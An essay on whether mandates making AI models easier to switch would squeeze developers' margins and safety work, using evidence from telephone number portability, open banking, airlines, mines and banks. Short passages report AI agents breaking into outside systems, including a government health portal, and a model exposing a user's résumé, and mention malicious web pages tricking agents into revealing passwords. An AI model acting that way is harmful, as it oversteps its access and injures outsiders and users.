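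The best open-weight model is also no longer especially cheap. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this matched the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and was half that of Claude Opus 5.5.

A model that uses many tokens can also look less expensive than it is when compared on price per token. Taboga gives the example of Kimi K3, which needed about 130 million output tokens to complete a set of tests that took the median model 63 million. Its prices per token were 40–50% below those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the bill for the whole set was only 29% lower. Kimi K3 was also about half as fast.

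Customers who want to switch may find that other developers lack the computing capacity to serve them. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Open weights ease this problem, since other companies can host the model. A closed developer that suddenly gained a large rival's customers would have to find the extra chips itself.

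### What a mandate would add

A mandate to make models interchangeable would add rather little for businesses that buy access through an API. Willison called Kimi K3.1 Pro with a tool made for any service that accepts OpenAI's request format. The model's Chinese developer had matched its American rival's format without any law requiring it.

Suppose $45,000 of the retailer's $60,000 switching cost is for reworking and testing prompts, and $15,000 is for moving data and reconnecting tools. If a mandate halved the $15,000, the total would fall to $52,500. The most the developer could overcharge the retailer without losing the account would fall from $2,500 a month to about $2,190. The split is a guess, but the effect would be dramatic only if the guess were very wrong. Firms that have built agents and stored memory on one developer's platform would gain more.

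The knowledge in employees' heads would stay where it is. In Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, this knowledge is the main source of lock-in. A business that runs a model learns how it fails and how to adapt it, and some of that is useless with another model. Their theoretical model has two periods:

1. An established developer sets its fee and decides how much technical material to publish.
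2. A business adapts the model, uses it and gains experience with it.
3. A rival enters, and the business decides whether to stay.

If experience matters enough, the developer charges a low fee at first, because heavy early use makes the business more likely to stay and pay later. Suppose a law requires the developer to publish everything that would help customers adapt its model. Some of that material also helps them adapt the rival's. If this makes it impossible to keep the business, the developer has no reason to keep its first fee low, so it raises it. The business may then use the model less than before the law, and that loss can outweigh the benefit of easier switching later. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". The trap can disappear if the business can carry its experience over to the rival's model.

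A switching mandate would probably prompt a similar response, although the result comes from a model without data and concerns a rule on disclosure, not portability. Developers would hand out fewer free credits if they expected to keep fewer of the customers who used them. This would limit the fall in their margins, since they would lose later income but also spend less on acquiring it. Start-ups that rely on those credits would be worse off.

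Consumers are in a different position, and the data above barely cover them. Nagle and Yue leave out chat subscriptions, and Demirer and colleagues look only at business use. Consumers stay with one assistant mostly because it remembers their past conversations.

Suppose a subscriber would pay $100 to avoid starting again and thinks a year ahead. They will tolerate an assistant worth up to $8.33 a month less to them than the best alternative. If a mandate let them move four-fifths of that value, their tolerance would fall by four-fifths, to $1.67, compared with a fall of an eighth for the retailer. Portable memory might therefore change the consumer market substantially even if it barely changed the business market. It is uncertain how much of an assistant's usefulness would survive the move, because a new model may make poor use of another model's notes. Users on free plans would see the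 difference in advertising, privacy or the quality of the answers instead of the price.

A mandate aimed at consumers would also target the customers least able to judge a developer's safety work. They might notice that a chatbot treats their teenager badly, but they can't be expected to notice that its developer now spends less time testing whether it could help someone misuse pathogens.

### What buyers pay for

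Most of the evidence on what influences customers concerns price and capability. *State of AI* (2026), an industry study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes businesses that pay high prices for critical tasks and hobbyists who move to whatever is cheap. It also notes that many open models priced near zero attracted few users because developers did not consider them reliable enough to build on. It concludes that models are "not yet a commodity".

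Demirer and colleagues found the same divide between uses. In late 2025, programmers chose models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translations used much weaker ones. Customers doing search engine optimization paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, and those doing translation paid $0.17. A developer can therefore lose translation customers to a cheaper rival without losing programmers.

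Some buyers also pay for assurance. Taboga notes that banks, hospitals, law firms and government offices need documented handling of data, audits, and a company they can hold liable. A file of downloaded parameters provides none of these. Nagle and Yue also mention trust and aversion to foreign models as possible reasons for the low use of open ones. This is the most encouraging evidence for people who think customers can discipline developers, since it suggests that some will pay several times as much for a supplier they trust. But neither paper's evidence shows how much of the premium is for trust rather than speed, habit or quality.

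The assurances these buyers want are also mostly about protecting themselves, such as by keeping a hospital's patient records safe, rather than protecting outsiders.

Ordinary subscribers may be less particular. Moonshot acknowledged that Kimi K3 could take too much initiative when instructions were ambiguous and make unexpected decisions for the user. Taboga reports that an earlier version had shown one user's résumé to somebody else. New subscribers overwhelmed the company anyway. Perhaps even more would have signed up without those problems, or perhaps few had heard of them. Either way, it is hard to see this episode as evidence that the market punishes carelessness quickly.

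### After the agent incidents

The incidents of 2026 are a better test, because they were public and some were serious. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. In one, an agent had broken into an Australian government health portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

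OpenAI's traffic on OpenRouter did not collapse after the disclosures. According to Liu's figures in the Chinese report on OpenRouter, use of GPT-6.1 Sol rose by 116% in the month to 22 November and use of GPT-6 Luna by 52%. This is only weak evidence that customers didn't mind. Sol was a recent model, and recent models tend to grow fast. The whole platform was also growing, and the large companies most likely to worry about such incidents mostly buy elsewhere. Isolating the effect would require following the same customers before and after the disclosures and comparing them with similar customers of a developer that had nothing to disclose.

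A customer who wanted to leave a developer over a break-in by its models had few alternatives, however easy it was to switch. Anthropic described break-ins by its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), and CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) covered a similar case at Meta.

The victims in these cases were also mostly outsiders. The retailer would have learned of the Australian breach from the news, if at all, and its refund agent would have worked as usual the next morning. If the retailer did react, it would probably be because it feared its own systems were next. That fear is a real incentive and may be the main way harm to outsiders affects sales.

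OpenAI published its cases itself. If customers punished developers for such disclosures, they would reward rivals that kept quiet, and easier switching would strengthen the incentive to withhold incidents. Requiring every developer to report incidents reduces this problem, because customers can then treat a clean record as some evidence of safety.

### Safeguards that get in the way

Customers can also leave because they find a developer too careful. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as the company explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). Fable 5 was then among the most expensive models on sale, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A customer paying that much for the best model available has some reason to object to being given a weaker one.

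OpenRouter's totals cannot show how many customers objected enough to leave. Anthropic still had a large share of spending there in the autumn, but by then it had released newer models and may have changed the safeguards. OpenRouter's 2025 request categories, such as programming, law and role-play, did not include one for security work, where one would expect the most complaints.

Such a safeguard affects some customers far more than others. A retailer's refund agent will hardly ever trigger a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests, but a firm that tests its clients' defenses may trigger it all day. Suppose firms of that kind provide 2% of a developer's revenue and half of them leave over the safeguard. The developer loses 1% of its revenue. If switching were harder and only a tenth left, it would lose 0.2%. In this example, easier switching makes the loss from a narrow safeguard five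 times as large, but the developer can probably still bear it.

If a clumsy filter bothered a fifth of all customers, the same rates of departure would reduce revenue by 10% instead of 2%, and the managers who wanted the filter might not persuade their colleagues to keep it. Customers who can leave easily therefore give developers a strong reason to make safeguards precise. They also give developers a reason to drop safeguards that can't be made precise, which may well include some protections against severe misuse.

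The safeguard drives away the people it was meant to stop, along with honest security firms. The developer loses little when those people leave, but the public gains nothing if an equally capable model will answer them. One developer's caution can keep an ability out of reach only for roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up. By Raschka's measure that lag is a few months, though a model that matches Fable on a general index may not match it at breaking into computers.

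### A buyer that could turn to rivals

The clearest case of a customer leaving over a safeguard is the US Defense Department's break with Anthropic in early 2026 over limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic would not allow the model to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar protections. The government labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

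The department had the freedom that supporters of easier switching want for every customer. Several developers sold models good enough for its purposes, so it could refuse one supplier's terms without giving up AI. It used that freedom to oppose a restriction that Anthropic regarded as a safeguard. Whoever was right about the restriction, the dispute shows that a customer's threat to leave pushes a developer toward what that customer wants, which may not be more safety.

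Anthropic kept its limits and lost the customer. It could afford to, because it had willing investors and plenty of other business. A company that depended on the contract might have given in, as critics who worry about thin margins would expect. A legal limit on the same uses, binding on every supplier, would have kept the department from finding a more accommodating one, but the department is part of the government that would have to enforce that limit.

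This case was unusual, so it supports only limited conclusions about other purchases. The supply-chain label threatened Anthropic's sales to other companies that work with the military, well beyond the loss of one account, and no retailer can put that kind of pressure on a supplier. The dispute was also about permitted uses, so we can infer little from it about how a buyer would react to, say, a month of extra testing before a release.

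Consumers responded in the other direction. Within days, Claude topped Apple's American chart of free apps. This is some evidence that a developer's stand on principle can win users, at least when it is widely reported. But download rankings don't show how many people gave up a rival's app, and free users bring in little money. Many may have installed Claude alongside ChatGPT and left their history in ChatGPT. Portable memory would have made it easier for them to switch completely.

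### Would safety ratings help?

News coverage of that kind is rare. Public ratings could in principle serve the same purpose every week, letting buyers compare developers' safety work without having to understand it. It is not known whether such ratings change purchases, and the main studies of demand can't answer the question because they don't include safety scores. Demirer and colleagues relate a model's use to its price, speed, delay and the length of text it accepts, while Nagle and Yue use price, benchmark scores and openness. OpenRouter's model pages list price, speed and data retention policies, all of which affect the buyer directly.

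If a rating agency graded AI models on safety, researchers could test whether the grades affect sales by comparing models that just reached a grade with models that just missed it. The two groups would be nearly equal in actual safety, so if their sales then diverged, the grade itself would be the likely reason. The test would work best where switching is easy, because a locked-in customer may agree with the rating and still stay.

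Large buyers could make ratings matter even if consumers don't read them. If hospitals, banks and insurers required a minimum grade in their contracts, a developer that fell below it would immediately lose business, even if its failing was in safety work that protects people other than its customers. The buyers would need a reason to require the grade, such as a regulator's demand or a lower insurance premium. The rating would then work much like a safety floor for the part of the market those buyers control.

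## What portability rules did to prices, margins and security in other industries

Critics of interoperability mandates expect easier switching to cut developers' margins. No mandate has yet made AI models much easier to replace, so the best evidence comes from industries where regulators have made switching easier, mainly telephones and banking. Economic theory doesn't settle whether margins would fall, because lock-in can lower prices as well as raise them.

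### Why lock-in doesn't always raise prices

Suppose a software company spends $100 a year to serve a customer, and a customer who switches to a rival after the first year loses $30 in time and trouble. In the second year a rival will offer the service for $100, so the current supplier can charge up to $130 and keep the customer. Each customer won in the first year brings a $30 profit in the second, and companies compete for that profit by cutting the first-year price to $70. The customer pays $200 over the two years, which equals the supplier's cost.

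In the simplest model in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey by Farrell and Klemperer (2006), lock-in changes when the customer pays but leaves the total the same. If a regulator abolishes the switching cost, the customer pays $100 each year. The companies make no profit over the two years, with or without the switching cost.

An unexpected rule would cost the companies more. A company that had sold the first year for $70, expecting to charge $130 later, could charge only $100 and would lose $30 on every existing customer. AI developers that have given out free credits to win customers would face a similar one-time loss.

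Farrell and Klemperer don't think real markets work this neatly. A very low first price attracts people who leave when it ends, and companies may spend their expected profits on marketing instead of discounts. If the first-year price can't go below $85, the customer pays $215 with lock-in and $200 without it. Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs probably raise prices on balance, and they favor policies that make products compatible. They add that a supplier can exploit locked-in customers with low quality instead of high prices. A locked-in retailer might pay the same as before for a model whose developer had become less careful.

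Banks also tend to offer new customers better terms. Di Filippo, Giordana and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Lending in the Euro Area*, examined more than seven million new business loans from January 2021 to June 2025. Firms that switched banks paid significantly lower interest than comparable firms that were already customers of the new bank. When the switching firms borrowed from that bank again, their terms moved back toward those of its other customers.

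Lock-in can even lower prices. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006) estimates from purchase records that orange juice and margarine shoppers behaved as if changing brand cost them 15–60% of the price. The paper then simulates how the brands would compete with and without that cost. In the published version, simulated prices were up to 18% lower with switching costs than without them.

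This happens because firms want both to raise prices to profit from loyal customers and to lower them to win customers who will be loyal later. When switching costs are moderate, many shoppers still change brands, so the motive to lower prices can be stronger. In one of Dubé and colleagues' simplest examples, customers stay loyal 77% of the time and the average price is still lower than it would be without switching costs. At higher switching costs, prices rise above what they would be without them. If firms ignore future profits, prices always rise with switching costs.

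These are simulations of grocery brands, and it is unclear where AI falls on the curve. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chat assistant and would pay $100 to avoid starting again has a switching cost of five monthly payments, far above what Dubé and colleagues estimated for juice. A rule that lowered a switching cost this high would be more likely to cut prices than one that lowered an already small one. Klemperer (2005) noted in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* that switching costs raise profits in most theoretical models, but that there was little convincing evidence from real markets. Studies of telephone number portability have since provided some.

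### Toll-free numbers in the United States

American companies printed their toll-free 800 numbers on advertisements, business cards and stationery. The three digits after 800 identified the telephone company, so a firm that switched to another had to change its number. On 1 May 1993, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made the numbers portable.

*Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* (Viard, 2007) used 219 AT&T contracts with large business customers from 1990 to 1994 to estimate how prices changed when toll-free numbers became portable. Some contracts covered only ordinary calls, for which numbers had always been portable, so they showed what would probably have happened to prices without the change. After allowing for AT&T's costs, average call prices in the contracts fell by 4.4% once toll-free numbers became portable. Toll-free service made up about 31%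 of the average contract, which implies that toll-free prices themselves fell by about 14%. Contracts without toll-free service showed no significant change.

Viard found that prices on contracts with toll-free service fell by 7.8% in total after the FCC's decision in August 1991, and that 3.4 points of that drop came before the rule took effect in May 1993. AI developers might likewise change their prices when legislators pass a mandate, before it applies. AT&T also cut prices more on its largest contracts, probably because the biggest customers had been the most locked in.

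Viard's figures for margins are harder to interpret. Viard reports in the introduction that overall margins on the average contract fell by 22%, but the detailed results give 6.9%. The two agree if 22% refers to a contract made up entirely of toll-free service, because 6.9 is about 31% of 22. Both depend on rough estimates of costs and how customers used the contracts. Viard also seems to use "margin" for the price after allowing for cost, so AT&T may have lost a larger share of its profit than either figure suggests.

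A small price cut can remove much of a company's margin. If a company charges 100 and keeps 20, a cut of 5 removes a quarter of its margin unless its costs also fall. A company that keeps 50 loses only a tenth. Under the earlier deterrent formula, the first company needs a larger rise in departures than the second to stay as careful as before.

Two features of this market make it a good test. The FCC did not let AT&T charge old and new customers different prices. Demand was also growing fast, which in theory makes lock-in more likely to hold prices down because firms have more new customers to compete for. Prices still fell when switching became easier. The AI market is growing fast too, but developers can give new customers special deals.

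### Mobile numbers

Many countries later let people keep their mobile numbers when they changed operator. Cho, Ferreira and Telang (2013), in *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare*, followed 47 operators in 15 EU countries from 1999 to 2006. Most of these countries adopted portability because the European Commission required it, so it is less likely that they timed it for when prices were about to fall anyway. Park (2011), in *The economic impact of wireless number portability*, studied the same reform in the United States. Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu (2025), in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition*, also studied the American reform, using data on the quality of each network. *Switching Costs and Introductory Pricing in the Wireless Service Industry* used individual customers' bills from Chile, which introduced portability in 2012.

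The largest study, *Out of the Trap* (Abolfathi, Fosfuri and Santamaria, 2022), reached the opposite result. It covered 563 operators in 178 countries from 2000 to 2017, and compared operators in countries that had adopted portability with operators in countries that had not, or not yet.

| Study | Where | What changed after portability |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 15 EU countries | Prices fell by at least 4.15% |
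| Park | United States | Prices fell by 0.97% on the smallest plans, 4.84% on medium plans and 6.81% on the largest |
| Chen and colleagues | United States | Monthly fees fell by 5.4%, and customers moved to better networks |
| *Switching Costs and Introductory Pricing* | Chile | Average price fell by 7.2% |
| Abolfathi and colleagues | 178 countries | Revenue per user rose by 16%, and operating profit rose too |

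Abolfathi and colleagues attribute the increase to how operators sold their plans. Operators attracted people with cheap prepaid plans and later moved them to more profitable monthly contracts. Lock-in made each prepaid customer more valuable, so operators competed fiercely on prepaid prices. Once customers could take their numbers elsewhere, a prepaid customer was no longer likely to become a contract customer of the same operator, so operators had less reason to offer cheap prepaid plans. Revenue per prepaid user rose by about 16%, while revenue per contract user hardly changed.

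Their formulas show how this can raise profits. Suppose two firms each sell a basic plan that costs nothing to provide and an advanced plan that costs $6 to provide. Customers start with the basic plan and later value the advanced one at $20 more. They see little difference between the two firms' basic plans (4 on the model's scale) but more between the advanced ones (10). If customers can't switch, the firms give away the basic plan and charge $17 for the advanced one. If customers can switch freely, the firms charge $4 and $16. A customer who buys both plans in turn then pays $20 instead of $17, and the firm's margin rises from $11 to $14.

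AI chat services also use free plans to attract people who may later pay. If paid plans differ from one another more than free plans do, portable memory could raise developers' margins, the opposite of what critics of mandates fear. Free plans might then become less generous. This is an inference from an economic model of mobile operators, and it would not apply to a business that buys model access directly from the start.

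Revenue per user is also an imperfect measure of price, because it rises if people call more or move to larger plans, even if every plan stays the same price or gets cheaper. Abolfathi and colleagues found that more customers moved to contracts, which explains part of the increase. But they also found that operating profit was about $47 million a quarter higher for the average operator, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that portability reduces margins. The price studies are better evidence of what a customer pays for a given plan, but the profit result is more relevant to the claim that easier switching leaves companies short of money.

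Portability rules may lower prices only if switching is quick. Lyons (2006), in *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability*, compared countries and found that portability reduced average prices and encouraged switching where transfers were rapid, for example under five days, but not where they were slow. The EU's Data Act gives providers 30 days to complete a switch, and longer in difficult cases. This delay may matter less for AI models than it did for phones, because a business can run two models side by side while it waits, but it would still have to pay for both.

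Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence here for the view that switching disciplines careless companies. Verizon, which had the best service in their data, and AT&T, which had the worst, cut their fees by nearly the same amount (5.6% and 5.7%). Verizon then gained 1.3 percentage points of market share, averaged over the cities studied, while AT&T lost 4.2. Customers seem to have put up with a poor network to keep their numbers, then left when they could take their numbers with them. The study covers January 2003 to June 2004 and compares results before and after the reform, without a group of unaffected customers, so other events may have contributed.

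Customers notice dropped calls immediately, so their move to better networks supports easier switching only where buyers can see the harm. Easier switching also does not always help small companies. Abolfathi and colleagues cite earlier work on mobile portability in which large operators responded with selective discounts and the market became more concentrated.

### Open banking and new competitors

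Open banking changes less than number portability does, because customers can share their account data with a new service and still keep their old account. Its clearest effect has been on the entry of new firms.

*Customer data access and fintech entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2024) counted 49 countries that had adopted such policies. An earlier draft (Babina, Buchak and Gornall, 2021) found that venture capital investment in fintech firms rose by 50% after adoption, and by more where the policy was more comprehensive. According to a Columbia Business School summary, countries that required banks to share data accounted for the increase. This suggests that voluntary sharing achieved little, and EU legislators reached the same conclusion about cloud companies.

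However, Babina and colleagues found that governments were more likely to adopt these policies where consumers trusted financial technology firms, and investors may have favored those countries anyway. Investment also doesn't show that the new firms competed successfully. British data give more direct evidence, since small businesses did start borrowing from new lenders that could see their accounts.

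The evidence on prices is thinner. *Does regulatory driven innovation affect traditional financial intermediaries* found lower interest rates on European syndicated loans, which groups of banks make to large borrowers, after open banking frameworks were introduced. The effect differed between phases of the policy. *Digital Banks* (Okuda and Vasilyev, 2026), a study of more than 8,000 banks, found that the entry and growth of digital banks reduced established banks' interest margins, mainly through competition for deposits. Together with the results on investment, this makes it plausible that open banking lowers margins by attracting competitors. But data-sharing rules were only one possible cause of the digital banks' arrival.

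Sharing data can also leave some customers worse off. In a model by Babina and colleagues, more data helps new lenders avoid bad borrowers, which encourages them to enter and compete. But people who are expensive to serve, or who prefer to keep their data private, may pay more. If AI developers could read a new customer's full history, they might likewise offer better terms to customers who cost little to serve, and might assume that customers who refused to share their history were expensive to serve.

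A portability mandate for AI would probably attract fewer new frontier developers than open banking attracted lenders. A small lender can use account data to make its first loans, but an AI developer with access to chat histories would still need the money to train a frontier model. Companies that build assistants on other developers' models, or host open-weight ones, are more likely to benefit.

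### What users did with the Digital Markets Act's tools

Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to let users move their data. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reviewed the first two years and reports that "thousands" of users had downloaded data with the new tools and around 40 outside companies had connected to them. Those users are a very small share of the platforms' many millions of European users. One of the connected companies, Fabric, helps people pass their data to AI agents so that the agents can understand them better.

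More people acted when a screen presented them with a choice. After Apple and Google had to show users a list of browsers, the small browser Aloha reported 250% growth in new users, and Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. On some platforms, more than 45% of users shown a consent screen refused to let their personal data be combined. Large percentage gains are easier to reach from a small base, and companies that benefit from a rule have reason to publicize its success. Still, the contrast suggests that people are much more likely to use a choice put in front of them than a download tool they have to look for.

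These figures measure use and switching, not whether any platform charged or earned less as a result. Apple and Google only began testing a tool for moving between their phones in December 2025, so its effects couldn't have appeared by then. An AI memory rule might have equally few users if it only offered an export file, but many more if it let a new assistant request the data during sign-up.

### Stolen numbers and licensed access to accounts

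Number portability also gave criminals a way to steal phone numbers. Many banks and email providers confirm a customer's identity by texting a code to their phone. In port-out fraud, a criminal poses as the victim, has the number moved to another operator, and uses the codes sent to it to enter the victim's accounts. In a SIM swap, the criminal has the number moved to a new SIM card at the same operator, which works without any portability rule. Published statistics often combine the two, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage portability caused.

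Regulators responded by adding checks. Since 2020, Australia has required operators to verify that the person requesting a transfer controls the number, for instance by sending a code to the existing phone. The Australian regulator reported a steep fall in unauthorized transfers afterward. In 2023, 20 years after mobile portability began in the United States, the FCC adopted rules that require operators to authenticate customers securely, notify them of transfer requests and let them lock their numbers. The effect of the American rules is harder to isolate because operators had already been tightening their own procedures.

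A check like this takes minutes, so it doesn't have to cancel the benefit of fast transfers that Lyons found. But a company about to lose a customer has a reason to make any check slow, and regulators have to watch for that.

Europe's original open banking law required firms that connect to banks to be licensed. It also required strong customer authentication, which usually means two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code from the customer's phone. European authorities have reported lower fraud rates on card payments that used it than on those that didn't. Criminals have adapted by persuading victims to approve payments themselves, which authentication can't prevent. These results concern payments in general, so they don't show what licensing achieved.

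The obvious AI equivalent of port-out fraud is a criminal having someone's chat history sent to the criminal's own account. Unlike stolen money, which a bank can often refund, a secret can't be recovered once a thief has read it. A memory rule should therefore require confirmation through the existing account from the first day. Experience with phones and banks suggests that such checks are practical and compatible with easy switching. They protect the person whose data moves, but they don't protect anyone from a dangerous model.

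### How far the comparison with AI holds

A mandate would probably change what businesses pay for models less than number portability changed phone prices. A phone number works the same way after a transfer. Portability removed what was probably the biggest obstacle to switching for a firm that had printed its number everywhere, and prices then fell by roughly 4–14% in the studies that found a decrease. A retailer that moves its prompts and records to a new model still has to check whether its agent grants the right refunds. On the earlier guess, a mandate would cut the retailer's switching cost by only an eighth.

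AI prices are also falling quickly without a mandate. If the price of a given level of ability halves every year, a one-time cut of 5% equals about 27 days of that decline, and a cut of 14% equals about 80 days. Customers would hardly notice either cut. Developers might, because their costs largely fall along with prices in the ordinary decline, while a cut forced by easier switching directly reduces their margins.

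The comparison with mobile number portability is closer for consumers, because the prospect of losing stored memories discourages them from switching, much as the prospect of losing a phone number did. But whether portability would raise or lower prices is least certain for consumers, because free plans give developers the same reason to raise prices that Abolfathi and colleagues found among mobile operators.

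Switching costs may also fall regardless of legislation. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that AI agents can translate data between services' formats and operate websites as a person would, so a company can no longer keep customers by refusing to build an export tool. On one test of website use, agents' success rate rose from about 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%. An agent could copy a user's chat history to a rival service and help the retailer rewrite its tool connections. It could also rerun the retailer's tests, though someone would still have to decide what counts as a right answer.

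Marro and Torr warn that a malicious web page can trick such an agent into revealing passwords or taking actions its user never intended. These transfers would also bypass the identity checks and licenses that regulators added for phone numbers and bank accounts. If agents make switching easy anyway, a mandate may affect developers' margins less than it affects whether customers can move their data through a secure channel.

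## Whether competition reduced safety in other industries

Easier switching lowered phone prices in most of the studies that measured them. Critics of mandates expect thinner margins to make companies take less care. Economists have tested this prediction on airlines, factories, banks, nuclear plants and hospitals, where accidents, failures or deaths are recorded. Few of the tests involve switching costs. Most examine what happened when profits fell, new rivals arrived or a government stopped setting prices. Only one, on a 2006 reform of English hospitals, examines a change that closely resembles a rule that helps customers leave.

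### Airlines

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether a poor financial year led to more accidents the next year. An airline whose operating margin rose by 7.6 percentage points had 7.4% fewer accidents per departure the following year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

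The main estimate narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. It becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years, so the explanation is probably not just that good managers produce both profits and safety. But profits did not vary at random, so some other problem could have hurt an airline's finances first and its safety later.

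Rose found the link between profits and accidents mainly among smaller airlines. There was no clear link among the largest, perhaps because they could raise money more easily or because inspectors watched them more closely. A frontier developer that can raise tens of billions of dollars is more like the largest airlines, at least while investors remain willing to fund it.

A later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a more complicated pattern. According to Brigham Young University, airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. If that is right, accidents are most likely when an airline is close to its profit goal.

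Even if low profits cause accidents, competition may not. The United States began to deregulate its airlines in 1978, letting them set their own fares and letting new ones enter. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reports that a passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Among established airlines, accidents per departure fell by 54%, and those that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%. If these airlines had saved money by neglecting maintenance, a larger share of their accidents would have begun with an equipment failure.

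*Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999), which uses data up to 1996, is a little less reassuring. Fatality rates kept falling, but accidents per departure, which had dropped steeply in the 1960s and 1970s, leveled off around 1980. Savage thinks it would be a stretch to blame deregulation for this, because no new technology comparable to the jet had arrived. He estimates that deregulation led to 9–12 extra deaths in the air each year, but saved 200–300 lives a year by getting people to fly instead of drive.

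Passengers on new airlines faced a 1 in 870,000 risk of death per flight, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. However, the figure for new airlines rests on three crashes at three of the 19 new airlines. When researchers counted all accidents, they generally found that new airlines did no worse than established ones.

Airline passengers can't inspect an engine, but they hear about crashes. Rose describes research finding that, before deregulation, a fatal crash had almost no effect on an airline's traffic. After deregulation, an airline that had a fatal crash lost about 10–15% of one month's traffic, most of it in the first two months. The post-deregulation estimate comes from only 13 crashes and is at best marginally significant. It fits the claim that customers punish carelessness more when they have a choice, but customers also seem to forgive it quickly. The earlier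 deterrent formula assumed that customers who leave never return, so the deterrent would be much weaker for a developer whose customers came back after two months.

Regulators could add to a manufacturer's losses after a crash. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979 and killed 273 people, its manufacturer lost about 10% of its market value in four days. It lost another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every DC-10. When another DC-10 crashed in 1989, the FAA did not ground the fleet, and the manufacturer's shares moved with the rest of the market.

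The same regulator also tightened its rules for small commuter airlines in 1978. Their passengers' death rate then fell by more than half, although Savage attributes most of the drop to larger planes with better engines. Competition increased while the regulator was setting minimum standards and raising them for part of the industry, so we can't infer from the airline record how competition would have affected safety without those standards.

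### Injuries at work

To find out whether a shortage of money causes accidents, a researcher would ideally give cash to some firms at random. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used three events that came fairly close:

1. In 2004, a tax holiday let American firms bring foreign profits home cheaply. Firms with such profits gained cash, and others didn't.
2. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, firms whose debts happened to fall due could not easily borrow again.
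3. Swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil companies had, including for plants they owned that produced no oil.

Cohn and Wardlaw compared official injury records from 2002 to 2009 for affected workplaces and similar workplaces elsewhere. In all three tests, injuries fell when cash increased and rose when it decreased. Scaled to a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, the changes were 8.7%, 11.9% and 8.4% of the average injury rate.

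These figures make the effect look larger than it was in practice. One standard deviation is 14.6% of a firm's total assets, while the tax holiday made available only about 4%. Injuries at the firms that benefited fell by about 2.4%.

The crisis test is the weakest of the three. The affected workplaces were in different industries from the unaffected ones, and their injury rates were already following a different trend before the crisis. Cohn and Wardlaw acknowledge this, and the result mostly held when they compared more closely matched workplaces. The three tests also rely on unrelated events, so they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way. But all three events changed how much cash firms had, not how much competition they faced, and a firm may respond differently to one bad year than to permanently lower margins.

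Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that each injury cost these firms $99,000, which would include lost production, insurance and the higher wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Firms short of cash still let injuries rise. A firm in the same position would probably cut back even more readily on protecting people whose injuries cost it nothing.

Higher profits can also make a workplace more dangerous when they come from higher prices. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines, whose income depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When the price of a mine's metal rose, so did its injuries and safety violations, because the output lost to each hour of precautions was now worth more. When only the mine's cash flow rose, injuries fell. The price effect was generally stronger.

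An AI developer could face both pressures. Cash reserves help it pay for a month of testing, but a large profit on each sale makes a month's delay expensive. A mandate that cut margins would weaken both effects. Critics who mention only the lost cash leave out the effect of profit on the cost of delay, which was the stronger of the two in mines.

### Banks

The longest-running debate about competition and risk is in banking, where the equivalent of an accident is a bank failure. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that a bank protected from competition has a valuable license, which it loses if it fails. When American states let in competitors, those licenses lost value and banks had less reason to be careful. Depositors didn't restrain them, because the government insured most deposits. This is close to the quality-premium theory, except that the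 penalty is being closed by a regulator rather than losing customers.

Keeley used a bank's stock-market value relative to its assets as a measure of market power. Among large American banking groups in the 1970s and 1980s, those with more market power by this measure kept more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that investors considered them safer. The main doubt about the measure is that good management also raises a bank's market value, and could make the bank safer regardless of competition.

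*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and De Nicoló, 2005) showed that competition can instead make banks safer when borrowers choose their own risks. A bank with little competition charges more for loans. A business paying 12% interest needs a riskier project than one paying 6%, so it is more likely to go bankrupt and leave the bank with a loss. When banks compete more, they charge lower rates, so borrowers take less risk and are more likely to repay.

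*Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (Martinez-Miera and Repullo, 2010) combines the two effects of lower interest rates, which reduce defaults but also reduce the income from good loans that covers losses on bad ones.

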